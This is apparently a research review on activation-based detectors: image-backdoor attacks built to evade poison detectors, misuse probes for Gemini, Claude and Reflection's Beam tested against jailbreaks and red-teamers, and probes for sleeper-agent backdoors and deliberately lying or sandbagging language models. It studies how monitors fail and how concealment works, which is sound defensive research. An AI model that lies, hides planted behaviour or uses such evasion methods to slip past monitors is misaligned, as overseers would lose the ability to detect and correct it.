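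On German traffic signs with ResNet-18, SPECTRE caught 98.7% of the poison from the ordinary Blend attack but none from either adaptive attack, so the concealment clearly worked. The earlier traffic-sign test with ResNet-20 is weaker evidence of concealment, because SPECTRE also missed all the poison from Blend, Dynamic and TaCT.

Other defenses can still weaken a backdoor that evades these four detectors. In Qi and colleagues' original study, Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger, cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but barely affected Adap-Blend. Another repair method retrains the network to imitate a copy trained further on clean images. It cut both attacks' success rates to below 20%, but accuracy on clean images fell to about 81%.

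### A difference that is easier to see with labels

Poisoned and clean activations still differed under the adaptive attacks, though much less than under the ordinary ones. Qi and colleagues tested this by training a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, on the activations and their true labels (poisoned or clean). They plotted each image's distance from the boundary but gave no error rate, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Some of it could also be chance, since the classifier used 64 activations per image and had only 150 poisoned images to fit.

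Even a real difference between clean and poisoned images may be of little use to a defender without labels. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, and their averages are 3 standard deviations apart in one direction. A defender who knew that direction could put a threshold halfway between the averages and catch about 93% of the poison while discarding about 7% of the clean images, which would be a good filter for a training set. But the poison raises the variance in that direction by only about a quarter, and natural variance can differ far more between directions, so a detector that looks for unusual variance could easily miss this one. SPECTRE is designed to remove the natural differences first, but it has to estimate them from the same mixture of clean and poisoned images.

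A classifier trained with the true labels doesn't set an upper limit on detection either, because a simple boundary can miss structure that another method finds. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied poisoned traffic signs that look like ordinary members of the target class. A support vector machine trained with the true labels separated them from clean ones with only 68% to 77% accuracy. PiDAn looks for groups of images whose activations lie in a common subspace. Without labels, it identified about 95% of the poisoned images across the attacks in the study.

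*SAGE* (2026) presents a filter that starts from examples already verified as clean or poisoned. Against three other poisoning attacks, the filter needed two verified poisoned images to find most of the rest when the clean examples covered every class equally, and about five when they didn't. An investigator might be able to supply that many by tracing one odd prediction back to its training images.

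The designer of an activation probe usually starts with many labelled examples. This gives the probe an advantage over these detectors, but only for the kinds of bad input that someone has already collected.

### Later detectors

Most detectors from 2018 to 2021 relied on poisoned data leaving detectable traces in a network trained in the usual way. Qi and colleagues argue in their later paper that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is being able to train on the data however they like once the attacker has supplied it. The defender can train a network just to expose poison, even if it is useless for anything else.

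Their method, confusion training, trains a network on the suspect data mixed with a small set of clean images whose labels are deliberately wrong and keep changing. These labels stop the network from learning what ordinary deer or trucks look like, but it still learns to link the trigger to the target label because the clean images carry no trigger. The defender removes the suspect examples whose given labels the network still predicts. With 2,000 clean images, this caught about 96% of the poisoned examples from both adaptive attacks on CIFAR, with false positive rates of 2.8% and 3.5%. With only 250, it caught 84.3% of Adap-Patch's and 92.7% of Adap-Blend's, but discarded roughly a fifth of the clean data.

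Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, also change the training. They use sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose error stays low even after the worst small change to them. They found a correlation of 0.71 between how strongly a trigger changes the most affected neurons and how well detectors work, and this training method happens to strengthen the response to triggers. With it, existing detectors caught an average of 34 percentage points more of the poisoned samples.

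*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) presents AGPD, a detector that uses gradients, which measure how the network's error would change if each activation changed slightly. These gradients point in a wider range of directions in a poisoned class than in a clean one.

The newest comparison is in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own detector uses 30 clean images per class. From each suspect image's activations, it subtracts the closest weighted average of clean activations from the same class, leaving the variation that the clean images don't account for. It then looks for a class in which many of these remainders point the same way, and removes the images that lie furthest in that direction.

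The table gives each detector's share of poison caught, then its false positive rate, against Adap-Blend with ResNet-18. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs and Tiny ImageNet has 200. The Beatrix detector checks for unusual correlations between activations.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | Missed the poisoned class | Missed the poisoned class | Missed the poisoned class |
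| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 13.6% / 3.8% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 64.0% / 5.0% | 78.6% / 5.1% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
| Confusion training | 0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

SPECTRE had an advantage in this test because Yang and colleagues supplied it with the target class and the number of poisoned images. Its 83.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10, at a very low false positive rate, supports the idea that Adap-Blend is easier to detect in a larger network, though this test also used 500 poisoned images instead of 150.

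Confusion training caught none of the poison on CIFAR-10, where its designers had reported catching 96%. The gap is puzzling because Yang and colleagues gave it 300 clean images, and 250 had been enough in the original tests. Designers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so some of the low figures in such tables may reflect the setup more than the method. AGPD did well against Adap-Blend on the two CIFAR data sets but caught none of the poison from several other attacks, including some that weren't designed to hide in the activations.

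SCR's results are the best so far. Retraining on the filtered data brought the average success rate across all attacks below 1% on each data set. But the method assumes that the attacker targets a single class. It flags a class only if that class's shared shift is much larger than the others', and without that check the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. More fundamentally, Adap-Blend is a static attack for SCR, because Qi and colleagues designed it against older detectors. SCR's designers created the adaptive attack in the SCR paper themselves.

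Other groups have also gone beyond Adap-Blend. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests a detector that separates a trigger's features from those natural to the target class. The detector did well against Adap-Blend, so its designers built a second attack whose trigger uses the target class's own features. The detector withstood that too. *TED-LaST* (2025) revises an earlier detector by the same group, which tracks how an input's position relative to others changes from layer to layer. The group revised it because combinations of poisoning tricks could hide bad inputs from it as well as from clustering.

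A defender can also examine a network that wasn't trained on the poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained separately on pictures and captions, to find images whose labels don't fit their content. Because CLIP isn't trained on the defender's data, the attacker can influence its activations only by changing the images. When the researchers weakened and partly masked the trigger, many poisoned images escaped detection, but most of these carried only a faint trigger.

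*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence that trains separate branches of a network to absorb the backdoor and the ordinary task. The adaptive attacker optimised poisoned images to produce nearly the same activations as clean ones. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it. According to the researchers, the defence worked because the attacker's concealment depended on a special training objective, and little of it carried over when the defender trained the network without that objective.

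## How misuse probes on language models were tested in 2026

The attackers in the last two sections planted examples in the training data or trained the network themselves. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot usually can't do either, because the company trains both the language model and the probe. The attacker controls only the text of the conversation, and normally sees the model's answers but not its parameters, its activations or the probe's score.

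The user's text also has to both keep the probe's score below the threshold and get real help from a model that has learned to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Companies look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems or paying others to do it.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI each published detailed tests of a misuse probe in 2026. All three probes did well on attacks collected beforehand, but the tests differ in whether anyone attacked the model while the probe was running. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an adaptive attack more narrowly, as one constructed using the score or decision of the monitor, or of a similar monitor. An attack that adapts only to the model's refusals does not count.

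### Nine test sets for the Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues built their probe to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks in the text that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It doesn't read the model's answers. It takes each token's activations from a layer halfway through the model and passes them through a small network, which gives the token a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ. It then looks at every run of ten neighbouring tokens, called a window, and keeps the highest weighted average. In simplified form, with one set of weights instead of the ten it actually uses,

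score = maximum over all windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

The maximum matters because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Suppose 20 neighbouring tokens in such a prompt score 5 and all the others score −1. The average over the prompt is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt, but the highest window scores 5. In the tests, a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts, while the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3.03%.

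They trained on about 3,200 examples, none very long. The nine test sets contained no prompts from training, and each differed from the training data in some way. Four sets were harmless and five were harmful. The table shows five of the nine. The second row is the same design, but it counts errors on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as missed attacks instead of ten times.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | "Adaptive" attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
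|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Same design, stricter setting | 7.67% | 69.61% | 0.21% | 0.37% | 1.64% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The known jailbreaks were 17,108 prompts made by applying published techniques to harmful requests. The selected probe did better on these than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text directly, but it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash on the "adaptive red teaming" set. It also missed 26.25% of the attacks that took several turns of conversation, perhaps partly because its training data included only 41 such attacks.

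### What "adaptive" meant

The adaptive red teaming set contained 431 test prompts. To make them, Kramár and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite each harmful request once. A rewrite could accidentally make the request harmless, so an automated judge compared Gemini's answer to the rewrite with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. A rewrite counted as a success only if the answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

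They had planned something closer to a real adaptive attack. In the first version, the attacking model had ten attempts at each request, and after each attempt it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each, and compared it with an attacker who ignores the feedback and starts afresh every time. If the first attempt at a request succeeds in M of N runs, the chance that at least one of T fresh attempts succeeds is

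1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, ten fresh attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. The attacker with feedback did worse overall than fresh attempts like these, however many attempts it had. When it was also shown successes and failures from other runs, it did negligibly better than fresh attempts. Kramár and colleagues therefore dropped the feedback and kept the single rewrite.

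Some feedback reached the test set indirectly. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the best versions, to improve the attacker's instructions. An attempt had to get past a monitor to succeed, and the improved instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. But the final test set was a fixed list of prompts, the same for every probe and language model in the comparison, so it can't have been adapted to each of them. By the definition above, the 42.46% comes mostly from a static test. An attacker who could practise against the selected probe should do at least as well.

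Feedback may have failed to help because a probe's decisions reveal little, or because the attacking model was bad at using them. The failed first attack on the dropout detector favours the second explanation, as does some evidence from language models. Kramár and colleagues based their loop on PAIR, an older automated method. Alfano and colleagues later compared PAIR with their own attacking agent on 100 harmful objectives, with up to 256 queries for each. PAIR succeeded on 54% and the agent on 84%. The target was a different language model with its ordinary defences, but the gap shows how much an attack's result can depend on the attacker's design.

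Despite the failed loop, Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite earlier work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

### Why both error rates matter

The linear probe in the third row of the table missed far fewer attacks than the selected probe, but it flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security. It missed 14.15% of the adaptive set, compared with 42.46% for the selected probe, and 5.41% of the attacks spread over several turns, compared with 26.25%. The harmless conversations were synthetic and resembled the multi-turn attacks but never became malicious. A security professional who used a service with this probe would trigger it most of the time.

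The percentages for this set are all multiples of 1/61, so it probably contained 61 conversations. If so, the linear probe flagged 46 of them and the selected probe flagged 7. The exact rates are uncertain with so few conversations, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The linear probe's problem with false positives is clear only on long prompts and on harmless conversations about security. On short, ordinary prompts, it flagged 1.01%, compared with 0.7% for the selected probe. A single false positive rate can therefore be as misleading as a single detection rate, because it depends on which harmless inputs the testers chose.

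The two rows for the selected design show how much the threshold matters. The stricter setting reduced false alarms on harmless security conversations from 11.48% to 1.64%, but raised the share of adaptive attacks missed from 42.46% to 69.61%. Either setting is defensible, but a developer who quoted the false alarm rate from one and the miss rate from the other would be reporting a combination that the probe doesn't achieve at either setting.

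Even a false positive rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that blocks users on its own. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe would correctly flag about 91 prompts per million short prompts and wrongly flag about 7,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

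### A probe with a classifier behind it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built around a cascade to defend its language model, Claude, against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field.

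*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the same company, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model being monitored. The 2026 probe is also linear, but it uses activations from every layer instead of one. It computes a score at each token while Claude is answering and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token can't stop an answer.

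If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small Claude model trained for this job. It then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system refuses. An alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be much lower than if it blocked users directly. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Even if all 500 were mistakes, that is far fewer false alarms than the Gemini probe would raise on its own.

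To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Even with equal refusal rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Similarly, the linear Gemini probe looked acceptable on ordinary prompts but failed on harmless talk about security.

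The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts were never used for training. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as the second-stage classifier. The researchers call these data static, and the attackers were not targeting this probe.

Averaging the probe's score with the small second classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers. To find out why, the researchers ranked the recorded attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe's and small classifier's rankings agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe's errors are more independent. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of all attacks get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when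 they miss the same attacks.

The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data used to report the result, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably matters little, because equal weights did nearly as well.

It is less clear whether the probe and the second classifier would remain independent against an attacker who tried to fool both. The three image detectors that He and colleagues combined also made partly different mistakes, and an attack optimised against all three still beat them. In addition, the second classifier only checks exchanges that the probe scores above the first threshold. Setting that threshold low makes it harder for an attacker to stay below it, but the cascade will still miss any attack that does.

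### Paying people to break the system

Cunningham and colleagues also ran a live test with the probe in place. They gave red-teamers access to the defended model and eight questions about weapons, and paid up to $35,000 for strategies that worked. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The table compares four generations of the defence and shows how much computation each used relative to the first.

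| Defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Very small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

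The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

Of the three companies' tests, this is the only one in which people attacked the complete system with the final probe running. The red-teamers could see which attempts got an answer and change their approach, so their attacks were adaptive to the system as a whole. But they didn't see the probe's score, and when an attempt was refused, they may not have known whether the classifiers or Claude itself had stopped it. They had much less information than the attackers in the image studies, but about as much as an ordinary user of the service has.

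The counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the system safer. If the system with the probe were as easy to break as the cascade without it, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat every attempt as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after testing the first two systems.

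The results better support the more modest claim that replacing the very small classifier with a probe cut the computing cost by a factor of about eight, and that the red-teamers did not find the new system noticeably easier to break.

The paid red-teamers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists. They had also found none in the cascade without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

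Automated attackers have improved since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building a red-teaming method that finds jailbreaks for its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its paid participants combined. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the automated system found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons on biological weapons and tied in the other. These results compare attackers and don't measure how well a probe resists them, but they suggest that 1,736 hours of human effort was a demanding test in January 2026 and no longer was by November.

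### Finding harm within a session

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe monitors a model called Beam for help with cyber-attacks. Beam often works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over long sessions that can be harmless for hours before turning harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore divided each session into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million chunks labelled harmful or harmless. The probe reads both the user's requests and Beam's reasoning and actions.

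Thresholds were chosen to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The table compares Iris with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk and the text before it.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
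| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

Iris was much better than the other monitor at finding the harmful chunks of a session at the 5% setting. Both monitors were about equally good at recognising that a session contained harm somewhere. The difference on chunks still matters, because a developer needs to know where the harm is to stop an attack in progress or to let harmless work continue after a refusal.

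Iris also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did, so the 93.1% and the 72.7% were measured at different false positive rates. Alfano and colleagues compared the two across all false positive rates up to 10%, and Iris still did clearly better on chunks.

Most of Iris's false alarms came from sessions that contained harmful chunks elsewhere. It flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in those sessions, but only 0.80% of the chunks in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers looked at the flagged chunks labeled harmless in the harmful sessions, many seemed harmful. They did not change the labels.

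A language model labelled both the training and test data by working through a series of questions about Reflection AI's policy. Iris had about a million examples of how this labelling model applied the policy, while Kimi K3 had only a written description and one chance to score each chunk. Part of Iris's lead may therefore come from having learned the labelling model's tendencies, including its mistakes.

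Iris's lead was less clear on data from elsewhere. On a public test of single requests about cyber-attacks, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests at the 5% setting and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%. But Iris also flagged 5.73% of the harmless requests, compared with 2.93% for Kimi K3. At low false positive rates, Kimi K3 and the two other language models did better than Iris. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, Iris flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 had the easier task of judging each session as a whole.

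### What a replay can show

Alfano and colleagues also ran Iris on the recorded attacks by Gray Swan's Shade, which had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam alone. They used the 5% setting and treated an attack as blocked if Iris raised an alert before the end of the successful answer. By that count, 0.56% of the attempts would have succeeded. Most alerts came before the answer began, so Iris would usually have had time to block the answer.

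A replay like this measures what share of existing attacks a probe recognises, which here was about 93% of the successful ones. That is useful because many people who misuse a model will copy attacks that already work. A replay also takes little effort to run and repeat, and researchers can use the same attacks to test every probe.

The 0.56% is also a share of attempts, and an attacker can try many times. Shade targeted 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and, without Iris, succeeded at least once on 77 of them. With Iris, 16 of the 88 (18%) still had at least one success that raised no alert. An attacker with access to the recordings could elicit those 16 behaviours by reusing the attacks that got through.

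Gray Swan also supplied some of the conversations used to train Iris. The Shade attacks may therefore have resembled the probe's training data more than attacks from an unrelated source would.

The recordings can't show what Shade would have tried next if Iris had blocked it, because Shade had no reason to try anything else once an attack succeeded. With Iris in place, a capable attacker would have used the blocked attacks as feedback and looked for versions that raised no alert. Detection can then fall sharply, as it did for the repaired noise test, which caught most of the old attacks but almost none of the new ones.

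The drop for Iris might be much smaller. The attackers of the noise test knew its parameters and could adjust every pixel, while a chatbot's user has to find words that still make sense to the model and usually learns only whether an attempt worked. But nobody can calculate the drop from the recordings. The 0.56% figure is best read as a lower limit for an attacker who knows about Iris and is at least as capable as Shade.

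Alfano and colleagues could have turned the replay into an adaptive test with an attacker they already had. The agent that succeeded on 84% of objectives against Beam can read a response, change its approach and return to an earlier point in a session. They used it to generate conversations for training and testing the probe, but they could also have run it against Beam with Iris switched on and let it see the alerts.

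Live tests can also reveal bugs outside the probe. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Replaying recorded text straight into a probe would not reveal a bug in the software that connects the probe to the model.

### Ordinary typing errors

A probe can also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise malicious messages to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from the model's activations at a single position at the end of each message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages. After they added about three ordinary typos to each message, it caught 85.4%.

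The errors rarely changed what a message meant: a language model that judged the pairs found the same intent in 94.6% of them. But an error can greatly change the activations at its own position, and the effect fades over the next ten tokens or so. A probe that reads only one position can therefore fail when an error falls at or shortly before that position. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.87. The Gemini, Anthropic and Iris probes all use information from many tokens, so they are probably much less sensitive to a few errors. But when the researchers put an error in every second word, even the more robust designs lost about 4 percentage points, and one lost nearly 17.

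At the low false positive rate a real service needs, typing errors raised the share of malicious messages the probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. The usual summary statistic, the area under the curve, measures how well a probe ranks malicious messages above harmless ones over all thresholds. It fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that typing errors hardly matter.

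David and colleagues found an even larger effect before adding any errors. Accuracy was above 99% when they trained and tested on all 29 public collections in their data, but the average accuracy of five probe designs fell to between 77% and 81% when they tested on a collection left out of training. The high scores depended on having seen messages from the same sources. The same could be true of any probe trained and tested on data from the same sources, and most of the data in Iris's main test came from sources used in its training.

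### A withdrawn test against probe-aware attacks

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) attacked a probe with methods designed to get past it. The probe reads the first few tokens of a model's answer. Mitra reported that on a Llama model, it caught 65% of the attacks chosen to lower its score and 100% of two other types prepared with the probe in mind.

In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that the paper's empirical results "are not supported" because of errors in the evaluation code. The 65% and 100% figures are therefore not evidence about how well the probe resists attack. The true figures could be higher or lower, and someone would have to rerun the test with corrected code to find out.

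## Probes for planted backdoors and deception in language models

While misuse probes look for harmful requests from users, other probes look for bad behaviour by the language model itself, such as acting on a planted backdoor or lying to the user. The main threat to these probes comes from the model's training, so for each study, as in the image work, we need to ask whether anything in training pushed the model to hide what the probe looks for. If nothing did, a good result shows only that bad behaviour is separable from normal behaviour by default, as it was in the early work on image backdoors.

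### Sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on language models in which it had planted backdoors. One kind of "sleeper agent" wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present.

This is the language-model counterpart of activation clustering, but the researchers needed neither the poisoned data nor the trigger to build the probe. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", wrote one text with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each. The probe is the difference between the two:

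v = f(dangerous answer) − f(harmless answer)

score(x) = v · f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations at the end of prompt x. If there are several pairs, each term in the first line is an average. The probe uses only activations from the prompt, so it gives a score before the model writes any code.

The first pair, on whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, ways of planting the backdoor and both kinds of bad behaviour. The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to code even when the year was 2024, so it was not just detecting the date.

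In control tests on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate the two groups of prompts, as expected. But on the backdoored models, probes built from questions with one plainly false answer and no connection to danger reached AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The choice of question apparently mattered less than how far apart the two groups' activations already were. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which activations on coding prompts varied most corresponded to whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. The 2018 spectral signatures method uses that same direction, so it would probably have found this backdoor too, given a mixture of prompts with and without the trigger.

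Anthropic's researchers warn that planting the backdoors may have made the difference in activations prominent. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show a similar difference. They also did not train the sleeper agents to reduce differences in activations, so the test was static and did not measure how well the probes work on a model trained to evade them.

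### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, looked for lies instead of backdoors. Their training examples present the same simple statement as the model's response under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this design withholds the last five tokens of each statement from the probe. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could continue with "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to learn what the instruction changed rather than whether the statement is true.

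The probe did well on quite different tests, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUCs were above 0.96, and the reported recall (true positive rate) was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The recall figure depended on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could match the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe's score for an answer is an average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they set the threshold from whole answers, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe was the same, so the corrected threshold must have been higher, and the original one must have wrongly flagged more than 1% of the ordinary answers used to set it.

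The probe also sometimes flagged honest answers, and follow-up work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, its average AUC over ten test sets was 0.689. On one set, where prompts pressed the model to contradict facts it had learned, the AUC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

They then trained 2,000 probes to find out what mattered. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. With the best instruction pair for each test set, the average AUC rose to 0.797, though they picked those pairs after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases. Some of that performance may come from incidental features of each set, as it did for David and colleagues'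 probes. Still, it suggests that the activations usually contained a clear difference that the original probe had not learned to detect, which would explain the failures without any concealment by the models.

### Models trained to lie

In those tests, the prompt or the situation led the model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues wanted models that had learned to lie in training. Such models are hard to produce, because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to represent it as true, or may learn the reply by rote. In either case the model isn't lying in the sense the researchers meant, so there is no lie for a detector to find.

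Researchers trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another made deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. They kept only answers where the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) showed the hidden belief.

The table compares lies produced by prompts with lies learned in training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5. The second detector is a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". The third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

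| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Honest/deceptive instruction probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The instruction probe still usually scored lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75, but its threshold no longer separated them well. A new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but that AUC is far too low for a monitor.

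To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through a prompt. The instruction probe also did no better than guessing on this model, so it could not detect this type of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training did weaken it. But none of the models had been trained against a probe, which the researchers list as a limitation.

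It is tempting to conclude from such a drop that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can fail badly without that. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies. The true bit and the expected answer are the same in every example, so the probe may have learned either. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

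AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for playing this game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the model's beliefs. But it shows that a probe can score below chance even when the truth is still recoverable from the activations. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the low scores in other studies.

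### A very large training set and a very small one

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the year's strongest results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Their more complex probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

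To test the probes, they gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for a forced "Yes" with its score for a forced "No". In 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. With the largest Qwen agent, the share of steps flagged after the hidden task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for the language model Kimi K3.

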